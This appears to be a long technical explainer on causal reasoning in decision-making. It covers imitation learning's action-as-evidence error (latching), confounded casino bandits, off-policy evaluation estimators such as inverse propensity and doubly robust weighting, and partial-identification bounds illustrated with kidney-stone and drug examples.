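After an action a and an observation o, there are two ways to update beliefs about θ (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"):

- Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × **P(a | θ)** × P(o | θ, a)
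- Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor in bold is the probability that the expert would have taken action a, given θ. The calculation should include this factor when the expert chose the action. It should omit the factor when the model chose the action without knowing θ, although the model still learns from the observation.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose that a model imitating this expert starts with no idea which arm is best and happens to pull arm 3. The two formulas give these probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

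| | Before the pull | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action as evidence | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| Action as intervention | 20% | 43% | 8% |

The model that treats its action as evidence assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being the best after pulling it, even when the pull loses. Pulling arm 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by 6, and losing divides them by only 3, so each losing pull would double those odds.

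Ortega and colleagues print three 20-round runs of each version of the model. Of the three models that treated actions as evidence, one pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times, another settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and the third found the best arm. All three runs that treated actions as interventions ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but a calculation also suggests that the mistake tends to last. When a model that treats its actions as evidence is nearly sure of a wrong arm, it copies an expert who favours that arm. On average, its own pulls then add about 0.90 per round to the log odds of the wrong arm against the best one, while the payoffs subtract only about 0.38.

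Clearer feedback can reverse this. By the same calculation, the model would start to abandon the wrong arm if the best arm paid more than about 86% of the time and the others less than about 14%. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible in tasks where the observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) found such tipping points in a similar five-armed game. The experiments varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong, and a small change in either could decide whether the imitator eventually matched the expert. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only a fifth of the trials even after 2,000 steps. Experts who made more mistakes were safer to imitate, because each of their actions was weaker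 evidence about θ. An imitator that treated its own actions as interventions matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information.

Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching", and they cite reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration by learned driving systems. A human driver may notice something that the car's sensors miss and brake for several seconds. A model trained on such drives can learn that braking usually follows braking, so if it brakes once for no good reason, it may keep braking. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated control tasks, imitators trained only on recorded demonstrations performed worse when they could see the history.

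The best arm in their game stays the same throughout an episode, so an imitator has time to find it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also allows the hidden information to change during an episode. When it does, early observations may be a poor guide to later ones.

Language models generate text one token at a time, using their earlier output as input, so they can make the same error. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who named an author in the training text often knew the answer, so the model may assign a higher probability to Maxwell being the author after generating that guess.

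*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured a related behavior in Google's Gemma2 models. The models were given a text version of a ten-armed slot machine, with a history that repeated one action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues compare the smaller model's behavior to latching and suspect that it comes from supervised pre-training. But a tendency to repeat text would produce the same result, so the test doesn't show that the model was inferring what an expert knew.

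### Letting the model see the frog

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching, which needs an expert who knows θ. At each step, the model predicts what the expert would do and then takes an action. The expert reveals the action it would have taken, and the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. The episode continues from the model's action, so the model learns to predict the expert from histories it produced itself.

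Stored demonstrations can't replace the expert in this method. If the model opens box 2 but the expert opened box 1 in the record, the rest of the record no longer applies. Switching to a record that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that episode. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of events, and they leave learning from demonstrations alone as an open question.

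Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also correct itself without an expert, by acting, recording what happens and retraining on the results. If the model opens 1,000 boxes at random, it will find about 500 frogs, and after retraining on those records it will predict about a 50% chance of a prize. Adding 1,000 of the expert's records would raise the prediction to 75%, so the old demonstrations must be a small enough share of the training data. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates the error, and they demonstrate this with decision transformers in simple games.

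This seems to conflict with a warning from Ortega and colleagues that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its mistakes. The difference is that the new records from the boxes include whether the model's guess was right. A model that trains on a web page with an invented author gets no such correction, and will treat the name as something a knowledgeable person wrote.

### A requested goal is a choice too

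Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to models that condition on a goal, including return-conditioned models. A user chooses the goal, just as an agent chooses an action, but the model treats the goal as an observed outcome and updates its estimate of θ, even though no one has observed that outcome.

In Park and Lee's clinic, the only patients who recovered were the youngest 30%, and all of them had received treatment 1. When asked for an action associated with recovery, a goal-conditioned model computes its answer as if the current patient belonged to that group. It therefore always selects treatment 1, although treatment 0 would cure more people. The model averages over P(θ | recovery) when it should average over P(θ), because the request for a recovery contains no information about the patient's age.

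Randomising past choices doesn't prevent this error, as the earlier example of choosing between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble showed. When the records also omit the reasons for past choices, a goal-conditioned model makes both errors.

### The casino that read its customers

So far, an uninformed agent has done best by ignoring what past choices revealed about θ. But the inclination an agent feels before it acts can sometimes give it the same kind of clue about its own situation. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows how valuable that inclination can be.

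A casino installs two slot machines and finds that two factors predict which one a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The gamblers don't realise this. Each factor is present half of the time, independently of the other. The machines detect both and adjust their payout rates to exploit the gamblers' habits:

| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
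|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |
| Machine 1 pays | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Machine 2 pays | 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination always get the worse rate in their column. Those who choose machine 1 win (10 + 20) / 2 = 15% of the time, and so do those who choose machine 2.

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors send random gamblers to random machines. Both machines pay these gamblers 30% of the time: (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 for machine 1 and (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 for machine 2. The casino passes the inspection, even though it pays its ordinary customers only half as often.

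The logged and randomised win rates both rank the machines equally, but a gambler can beat both rates by choosing the machine they don't feel inclined to play. Someone inclined towards machine 1 would win (50 + 40) / 2 = 45% of the time on machine 2, and someone inclined towards machine 2 would win equally often on machine 1.

The gambler doesn't need to know about the drinks or the lights to work this out. Half of all gamblers lean towards machine 1 and half towards machine 2. Machine 2's randomised rate of 30% is therefore the average of its rate for the first group, which nobody has observed, and its rate for the second, which the logs give as 15%:

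0.30 = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.15, so q = 0.45

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that with two actions, logs and a randomised record are enough to estimate how each action would turn out for people who would have chosen the other. With three or more, the equation linking the logs to the randomised record for each action has at least two unknowns, which are the action's average outcomes among people who would have chosen each of the others. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl suggest asking people what they are about to do and then randomising the action among those who give the same answer.

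They also give a second set of payout rates, where the logs and the experiment rank the machines differently:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers who chose it freely | 40% | 15% |
| Gamblers sent to it at random | 35% | 37.5% |
| Everyone inclined towards machine 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone inclined towards machine 2 | 30% | 15% |

Machine 2 does better in the experiment, even though machine 1 does better in the logs. Always playing machine 2 would win 37.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for following one's inclination. Always going against one's inclination would win (60 + 30) / 2 = 45% of the time, because people do better on the machine they don't want to play.

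Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 plays with each set of rates and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They measured regret, the expected winnings lost by not always choosing the best machine. In the first casino, a standard learning method that ignored inclinations had an average regret of 150, as expected from losing 15 percentage points on each of 1,000 plays. Adding the inclination as an input reduced the regret to 11, and starting from the logged rates as well reduced it to about 1. In the second casino, the three methods had regrets of 84, 13 and 5.

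### Ranking by everything the agent knows

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy that uses an agent's inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it, because the agent can always disregard its inclination. The two policies do equally well if no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the outcome.

They can also do equally well when there is a hidden factor. For the youngest 80% of patients in Park and Lee's clinic, treatment 0 works 50% of the time and treatment 1 works 37.5% of the time when the physician is inclined to prescribe treatment 1. Neither treatment works when the physician is inclined to prescribe treatment 0. Treatment 0 is therefore at least as good in both cases, so knowing the physician's inclination doesn't change the decision.

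In the casino example from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, a gambler who notices an inclination towards one machine can include it in x, the information available before acting. The usual rule of ranking actions by E[R | do(a), x] then works. For the inspectors, who assign gamblers to machines without asking about inclinations, both machines have a rate of 30%. For a gambler who feels drawn to machine 1, the rates are 15% on machine 1 and 45% on machine 2. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl present the casino as a case where ranking by the effect of an action is not enough, but this is true only of the average effect over all gamblers.

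The agent should therefore rank actions by their effects given everything it knows when it decides. That knowledge includes the results of its earlier actions and any inclination it has noticed. It doesn't include what an observer could infer from seeing an expert take the action, because the agent hasn't received the expert's information. In the prize-or-frog game, the chance of finding the prize in box 1 is 1/2 for an agent that doesn't know where the prize is, and 1 for an agent that knows it is there.

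Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out that an automated system that replaces people and discards their judgement may perform worse, because their inclinations can contain information that no sensor records. A system could instead ask a physician what they would prescribe and then recommend something else. This works only if the physician's answer depends on the patient in the same way as the prescriptions in the logs did. A physician who knows that the system usually recommends the opposite might answer differently.

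An agent may also know something that the records omit. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies learners that can see the missing information when they act, and proves that imitating the recorded expert can still be catastrophic. Suppose the learner knows where the prize is, but the records show only that an expert opened each box half the time. Those records are consistent with both an expert who always found the prize and one who always found the frog. The learner couldn't tell which expert it was copying unless it had some information about the rewards.

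## How is a causal ranking computed when the reasons for past choices were recorded?

An analyst who knows what influenced past choices can use logged data to rank actions by their effects. The work has five steps:

1. State the decision and its options. Each option has to mean the same thing in every case, and one case's action mustn't affect another case's outcome.
2. List everything that influenced both the past choices and the outcomes, preferably by asking the people who chose, and make sure the records include it.
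3. Check that the behaviour policy sometimes took each action in each kind of situation. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity.
4. Estimate the average outcome of each action.
5. Test the result on cases that played no part in fitting the models or choosing the winner, and in a small randomised trial if possible.

There are three standard ways to do the fourth step. The kidney stone example can illustrate all of them, assuming again that stone size was the only confounder.

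### Modelling the outcome

The most direct method is to fit a model m(a, z) that predicts the outcome from the action a and the confounders z. The analyst then averages its predictions for action a over all n cases, including those that received a different action:

V(a) = (1/n) Σ_i m(a, z_i)

For the kidney stones, the model can be a table of success rates by operation and stone size. Averaging those rates over the stone sizes of all patients gives the back-door sum, which is 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery. With dozens of confounders, a table would have too many empty cells, so the analyst needs a regression or a neural network, and any systematic error in that model carries over into the ranking.

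### Weighting by inverse propensity

The second method models the choices instead of the outcomes. The propensity β(a | z) is the probability that the behaviour policy chose action a in a case with confounders z. Each case that received action a counts 1/β(a | z) times:

V(a) = (1/n) Σ_{i: a_i = a} r_i / β(a | z_i)

Surgeons used open surgery on 87 of the 357 small stones, a propensity of about 0.24, and on 263 of the 343 large ones, about 0.77. So each open operation on a small stone stands for 4.1 patients, and each one on a large stone stands for 1.3. The propensities for keyhole surgery are about 0.76 and 0.23. Using more decimal places, the estimates are:

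- Open surgery: (81 / 0.2437 + 192 / 0.7668) / 700 = (332.4 + 250.4) / 700 = 0.833
- Keyhole surgery: (234 / 0.7563 + 55 / 0.2332) / 700 = (309.4 + 235.8) / 700 = 0.779

These results match the back-door figures exactly, because dividing 81 by 87/357 is the same as multiplying the success rate of 81/87 by 357. With many confounders, the two methods rely on different models and can give different results.

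The analyst can check the weights before looking at any outcomes. After weighting, the 87 small stones treated by open surgery count as 357 of 700, as they should, because 357 of all 700 patients had small stones.

### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model and adds a weighted average of its errors:

V(a) = (1/n) Σ_i m(a, z_i) + (1/n) Σ_{i: a_i = a} [r_i − m(a, z_i)] / β(a | z_i)

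Suppose a bad outcome model ignores stone size and predicts a 78% success rate for every open operation. It predicts 67.9 successes among the 87 small stones, 13.1 too few, and 205.1 among the 263 large ones, 13.1 too many. Weighting these errors (actual minus predicted successes) gives 53.9 and −17.1, whereas the unweighted errors would cancel. The weighted errors sum to 36.8, which, divided by 700 patients, adds 5.3 percentage points and raises the estimate to 83%.

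Now suppose the outcome model is right but the propensities are wrong, say 0.5 for everyone. Within each stone size, the outcome model's errors add up to zero. Their sum is still zero after each is multiplied by the same wrong weight, so the estimate stays at 83%.

| Outcome model | Propensities | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses stone size | Use stone size | 83% | 78% |
| Ignores it | Use stone size | 83% | 78% |
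| Uses stone size | Ignore it | 83% | 78% |
| Ignores it | Ignore it | 78% | 83% |

A short calculation shows why this works in general. Among cases with the same z, let m\* be the true average outcome and β\* the true propensity. The estimator's average error for these cases is

(m − m\*) × (1 − β\*/β)

The error is zero if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the error is usually the product of two small numbers, but the second factor, which depends on the propensity model, can be large when propensities are small. If the true propensity is 0.05 and the model estimates 0.01, that factor is −4, so the correction makes the outcome model's error four times as large and reverses its sign.

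(Ge and colleagues also print a version for policies that mix actions, in which the average value of the situation replaces the prediction for the action taken. That version is right if the propensities are right, but generally not if only the outcome model is.)

### When an action was rarely taken

None of these estimators can make up for the missing overlap in Park and Lee's clinic, where no younger patient received treatment 0. There are no such patients to weight more heavily, and an outcome model would have to extrapolate from older patients. The analyst can still evaluate some policies because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, evaluating a policy requires overlap only for the actions it would take.

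The estimate is also unreliable when overlap barely holds. If surgeons had used keyhole surgery on only 2 of the 343 large stones, each of those operations would represent about 172 patients. A different result in one would move the estimate for keyhole surgery by about 25 percentage points.

A common way to measure this is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is the weight of each case. For open surgery it is 256, so the 350 weighted operations are about as informative as 256 equally weighted ones.

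Many analysts cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it, because rare cases then count too little. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses capped weights to evaluate policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also restricts the policies to actions with enough overlap and repeats the analysis without the cap as a check.

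Some systems have no overlap at all. A search engine may always show the same list of results for the same query, so its logs contain no direct evidence about any other list. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) points out that most research on evaluating such lists tries to reduce variance, whereas the main source of error here is bias. More logs from the same system wouldn't reduce this bias.

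### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for a variable that the action affects, like the bleeding in the surgery example, hides part of the action's effect. Ge and colleagues give another example, the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Intravenous fluid can change the score, which in turn affects the risk of death. But a score taken before treatment may have been a reason for giving the fluid, in which case the analyst should adjust for it.

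Conditioning on a common effect of the action and the outcome can bias the comparison between actions, even in a randomised trial. Suppose 200 patients are assigned by coin toss, 100 to a useless drug and 100 to no treatment, and half of each group recovers. Everyone on the drug returns to the clinic because of side effects, but the others return only if they are still ill. Among the patients who return, the recovery rate is 50% with the drug and 0% without it. An analyst who adjusted for return visits, or who had records only of patients who returned, would conclude that the drug works.

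### Several decisions in a row

When decisions are repeated, the same variable can be an effect of one decision and a confounder for the next. A SOFA score taken between two doses of fluid is partly a result of the first dose and may influence the size of the second. Including the score in a single regression on both doses hides part of the first dose's effect, while omitting it leaves the second dose confounded. The solution is to analyze each decision separately and adjust only for what came before it.

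*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates this with Fast Track, a programme for children with behavioural problems. At the end of each semester, a counsellor rates how well each family is functioning, and the rating determines how many home visits the family gets the next semester. The families that are struggling most therefore get the most visits.

The survey includes a simulation of a simplified version with two decisions. A regression of the final outcome on the total number of visits made visits appear harmful. Following it meant making no visits, which achieved 81% of the best possible value. Visiting every family would have achieved 94%, and methods that worked backwards from the last decision, adjusting for the family's rating at each one, achieved over 99%.

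### Why the weights multiply

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from another policy's logs. The estimators extend to it, but weighting becomes much less stable as episodes get longer.

Let h_t be everything recorded before decision t. The probability of an episode is again a product of action factors and state factors. The environment supplies the same state factors whichever policy is acting, so they cancel in the ratio between the new policy π and the behaviour policy β. The weight of an episode is what remains:

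w = Π_t π(a_t | h_t) / β(a_t | h_t)

Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the new policy always takes the same action in a given situation. Each matching step multiplies the weight by 2, and one mismatch makes it 0. After H steps, an episode has a weight of 2^H with probability 1/2^H and otherwise 0. The expected weight is always 1, but the variance is 2^H − 1, which is 3 after two steps, 1,023 after ten, and over a million after twenty.

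The survey works through a case of this kind, in which an operator decides four times whether to replace an engine. The log holds twelve episodes, and only one matches the new policy at all four decisions. That episode gets a weight of 16 and the other eleven get 0, so the estimate of 2.97 comes entirely from one engine. The true value is 2.05. With ten decisions, 21 of the 40 simulated logs contained no fully matching episode.

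The variance of the weights can become huge even when the two policies are not so different. In a longer simulation of the home visits, both policies chose at random, but with different probabilities. The variance was 2.8 for 4 decisions, 256 for 16, and 5.8 billion for 64.

Analysts can reduce the variance of the weights in several ways. A later choice can't affect an earlier reward, so the reward at step t needs only the ratios up to t. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes also helps, but it introduces a small bias. A more powerful method compares how often the two policies visit each state, which avoids multiplying ratios over the whole episode. In the same simulation, the variance of this method's weights was only 6.3 for 64 decisions. But the method is valid only if the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

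Assuming that the current state captures all the relevant history also affects how precise any method's estimates can be. In *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning* (2025), Uehara, Shi and Kallus discuss the efficiency bound, a floor on the variance of well-behaved estimators in large samples. According to the survey's account of their work, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps without this assumption, while polynomial growth is possible with it.

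### Using action values instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product of ratios by extending the outcome model backwards through time. At the last step, the analyst fits a model that predicts the reward from the state s and action a. At each earlier step, the model predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state s′ under the new policy:

Q_t(s, a) ≈ E[r_t + Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) | s, a]

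The estimated value of the policy is the average of Q₁ over the starting states and the policy's first actions.

However, this method relies more heavily on its model. The current state must again be sufficient unless the analyst uses the whole history, which makes the model much harder to fit. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true values, and any error in the estimates for a late step carries into those for earlier steps. Poor overlap is also harder to notice, because a fitted model will output a plausible number even for an action that nobody ever took, whereas weighting with too few matching episodes gives erratic estimates or none.

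The doubly robust estimator can use the ratios to correct the action values at every step. The survey tested all three approaches on 500 simulated episodes of 16 home-visit decisions, repeated 500 times. The table gives the typical size of the error (the root mean squared error):

| Method | Both models right | Outcome model wrong | Propensities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
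| Weighting | 1.14 | 1.14 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Doubly robust | 0.76 | 0.78 | 6.42 | 7.86 |

The doubly robust estimates were close to the truth on average unless both models were wrong, as the theory predicts. But single estimates were often far off, and an analyst with one log gets only one. Action values from the wrong outcome model were more accurate here than doubly robust estimates with both models right, though a worse outcome model could reverse that.

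The comparison also depends on the number of decisions. In a one-decision simulation with 1,000 cases, correct propensities, and an outcome model that left out an important interaction, the doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 0.076, compared with 0.093 for the outcome model alone.

### The assumption behind all of these methods

Every method so far assumes no hidden confounders. Let R(a) be the outcome a case would have had under action a, whichever action it actually received. The assumption is that among cases with the same recorded z, R(a) is unrelated to the action taken. For a sequence of decisions, this must hold at each one, given the history up to that point.

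Offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from logged data, usually makes the same assumption. Ge and colleagues note that many classical methods in the field rely on this assumption implicitly, without describing the problem in causal terms. The assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulated robot task, because a program chose the actions and all of its inputs can be logged. It can fail for medical records, because a doctor may respond to how a patient looks or sounds, which the records often leave out.

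If the kidney-stone records had omitted stone size, all three estimators would have given the reversed ranking in the last row of the first table. The overlap check wouldn't have revealed the problem, since each operation was used in half of the cases. Without a randomised trial, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the ranking.

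### How well the estimates rank policies

An estimator can be inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. Suppose two policies are truly worth 10 and 9. Estimates of 7 and 6 are far off but rank the policies correctly. Estimates of 9.4 and 9.5 are closer to the true values but reverse the ranking, so deploying the policy with the higher estimate would give a regret of 1, the difference between the true values. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which deals with advertising systems, therefore measures regret as well as accuracy.

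Measuring regret requires the true value of every policy, but ordinary logs don't show what would have happened under other actions. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that most benchmarks are wholly or partly simulated for this reason. Their designers usually also decide how the logged actions are chosen, so a good score is little evidence that a method will work on data with hidden confounders.

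Recent results don't show that one estimator is best. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies how to choose which k people should receive a benefit that costs the same for each. Averaged over five datasets, either outcome modelling or weighting had the lower regret, depending on whether there were three or seven candidate policies.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compares four policies for looking up an insurer's rules before the insurer decides whether to approve a treatment. Weighting and fitted Q evaluation ranked the same policies third and fourth but different policies first. The paper nevertheless describes the ranking as agreeing with tests that ran the policies. Both estimates also came from the data used to train the policies, so they are a weaker check than estimates from fresh records.

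A ranking can remain uncertain even when the propensities are known. The economics survey describes an evaluation based on HeartSteps, a trial that randomised activity suggestions on the phones of 44 sedentary adults, up to five times a day for 42 days. The analysis used data from 37 of them to compare three policies, scored by the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour. Sending suggestions only at home or work scored 3.155, sending them whenever the person was available scored 3.127, and sending none scored 2.962. The 95% interval for the difference between the first and last policies ran from −0.016 to 0.402, which includes zero, so even the order of those two was uncertain.

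Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours policies whose value is overestimated, as it does with action values. Ge and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, pessimism, which ranks policies by a lower confidence bound. A policy estimated at 85% with a margin of 10 points would then rank below one estimated at 82% with a margin of 2. This protects against estimates that are high by chance, but it favours policies close to past practice, because those have the most data.

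## What can be ranked when some of the reasons are unknown?

If the records leave out a confounder, an analyst can't use them to calculate an action's average outcome, but can use them to limit the range of possible values. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 60% of their patients, of whom 80% recovered, and treatment B to the other 40%, of whom 50% recovered. Nobody recorded why each patient got that treatment.

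If everyone had received A, the patients who did receive it would still have recovered 80% of the time. They contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the overall rate. The other 40% of patients might all have recovered with A, or none of them might have. The recovery rate for A is therefore somewhere between 0.48 and 0.88. For B, the same reasoning gives 0.20 to 0.80. The general formula is

P(success, a) ≤ P(success | do(a)) ≤ P(success, a) + 1 − P(a)

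where P(success, a) is the share of all cases that received action a and succeeded. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, credit these limits to Robins and Manski, who derived them independently. Economists usually call them Manski bounds. They also work for outcomes other than yes or no, as long as the outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

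The width of each interval is the share of cases that did not receive the action, as Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. More records of the same kind can't narrow it, because the new cases have missing outcomes too.

### Why logs alone never settle the order

The intervals for A and B overlap between 0.48 and 0.80. Intervals of this kind always overlap or touch, and the proof takes three steps:

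1. The share of cases that received A and succeeded can't exceed the share that received A, so P(success, A) ≤ P(A).
2. No case received both actions, so P(A) ≤ 1 − P(B).
3. Adding P(success, B) to the right-hand side can only increase it, so P(success, A) ≤ P(success, B) + 1 − P(B).

The left side of the last line is the lowest possible rate for A, and the right side is the highest possible rate for B, so A's lowest rate never exceeds B's highest. By the same argument with A and B swapped, B's lowest rate never exceeds A's highest.

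Without further assumptions, the missing outcomes for A don't constrain the missing outcomes for B, so every combination of rates within the two intervals is possible. We therefore can't establish from the logs that either action is strictly better. The strongest possible evidence for A would be that everyone who received A succeeded and everyone who received B failed. Even then, the intervals would touch at a single point, so A would be at least as good as B, but the two could be equal.

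The proof holds for any two actions, however many are available, and within any group of similar cases. The kidney-stone totals give intervals of 0.39 to 0.89 for open surgery and 0.41 to 0.91 for keyhole surgery, so an analyst with only those totals couldn't rule out either ranking.

### Assuming the direction of the bias

The analyst has to add an assumption to rank the actions. Richardson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. In each group, 500 patients died, or 36% of those who took AZT and 83% of those who didn't. Without an added assumption, these data are consistent with AZT lowering the death rate by as much as 70 percentage points or raising it by as much as 30.

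Now suppose the patients who chose AZT were sicker, meaning they would have been at least as likely to die as the others, with or without AZT. Then at most 36% of the others would have died if they had taken AZT, so the death rate if everyone took it is at most 36%. By the same argument, the death rate if no one took it is at least 83%. AZT therefore lowers the death rate by at least 48 percentage points. If healthier patients chose AZT instead, the effect could be anything from a reduction of 48 points to an increase of 30. The conclusion depends on an assumption about which patients were sicker, which we can't test with the data.

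Knowing the direction of the bias isn't always enough to rank two treatments. Surgeons mostly used open surgery for the harder kidney-stone cases. Adding that assumption to the totals raises the lowest possible success rate for open surgery to 78% and reduces the highest possible rate for keyhole surgery to 83%, but the two intervals still overlap.

A stronger assumption is that a treatment never harms anyone. The lowest possible effect is then zero, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes. This assumption may be reasonable for a flu vaccine, but making it when the question is whether a treatment does more harm than good means assuming the answer.

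### Limiting the influence of hidden reasons

An analyst may not know the direction of the bias but may still doubt that it is very large. In the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis that Richardson and colleagues describe, a single hidden factor is either present or absent and has the same effect on the outcome whichever treatment a patient receives. The bias in the observed gap is then the product of two numbers:

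bias = (effect of the factor on the outcome) × (difference in how common it is between the groups)

Patients on treatment A recovered 30 percentage points more often than patients on B. A factor that raised the chance of recovery by 60 points and was 50 points more common among patients on A would explain the whole gap. A factor with a smaller effect and a smaller difference in frequency between the groups would leave A ahead.

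Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, instead limit how much the hidden factor could have influenced the choice of treatment. They use a limit called Γ (gamma) from the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced. Let e be the propensity calculated from the records and e\* the true propensity for a particular patient, given everything that influenced the choice. The model assumes that

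1/Γ ≤ [e\* / (1 − e\*)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, hidden reasons could have at most doubled or halved a patient's odds of receiving the treatment.

The recorded propensity for A is 60%, or odds of 1.5. With Γ = 2, the true odds for a given patient lie between 0.75 and 3, so the true propensity e\* lies between 43% and 75%. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each patient on A 1/e\* times, so a patient's weight could be anywhere from 1.33 to 2.33.

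Out of every 100 patients, 60 received A, and 12 of those did not recover. In the worst case for A, each of the 12 stands for 2.33 patients, or 28 in total, and A's recovery rate is 72%. In the best case, each stands for 1.33 patients, or 16 in total, and the rate is 84%. Repeating the calculation for B and for other limits gives:

| Limit on hidden influence | Recovery rate with A | Recovery rate with B |
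|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Γ = 1.5 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Γ = 2.5 | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

A ranks first as long as Γ is below 2.5, but the analyst can't determine Γ from the records. A common approach is to leave out each recorded variable in turn, see how much the odds of treatment change, and ask whether a missing variable could plausibly change them as much. Real confounders can exceed 2.5, as stone size did by changing the odds of open surgery by a factor of about 3 in each direction.

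The intervals also depend on the formula used to calculate them. Kallus and Zhou's formula chooses the weights and then rescales them, which can push some past their limits. In this example, it gives A a lowest rate of 0.70 and B a highest rate of 0.70 when Γ is 2, so the intervals already touch. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula for the narrowest intervals the assumption allows, and criticises the earlier method as numerically unstable. For decisions in sequence, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same limit to the behaviour policy in every state.

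### Improving on a baseline

Kallus and Zhou use these limits to choose a policy. The user names a baseline, such as current medical practice, and the method picks the policy with the best worst-case result relative to that baseline. Because the baseline is always an option, the chosen policy won't do worse than it, apart from sampling error, if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding.

The choice of baseline can determine which option the method selects. If Γ is 3, A's lowest possible rate is 0.64 and B's highest is 0.70. A hospital that currently uses B could lose up to 6 percentage points by switching to A, and one that uses A could lose even more by switching to B, so under this method each hospital keeps its current option.

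Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, using data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, women on the therapy had more of it, and the investigators stopped that arm early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records didn't fully capture.

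They trained their method on data from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated its policies on data from 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment. They varied the bonus to create cases where treatment helped few, some, or nearly all of the women.

- When treatment helped few women, standard methods did harm by treating too many. The cautious method treated almost nobody.
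- When it helped some women, standard methods still did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious method did better for moderate values of Γ.
- When it helped nearly everyone, the standard weighting method did better, because the cautious one withheld a useful treatment.

A user who doesn't know which case applies can't tell in advance whether caution will do more good than harm. The bonus was also invented, so the test is better evidence about the method than about hormone therapy.

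### Worst case or largest regret

Even when the intervals overlap, someone has to choose. The worst-case rule ranks each action by its lowest possible rate. For the intervals without a limit on Γ, it chooses A, with 0.48 against 0.20. The minimax-regret rule considers how much each choice could lose compared with the best alternative:

- Choosing A could lose at most 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32.
- Choosing B could lose at most 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68.

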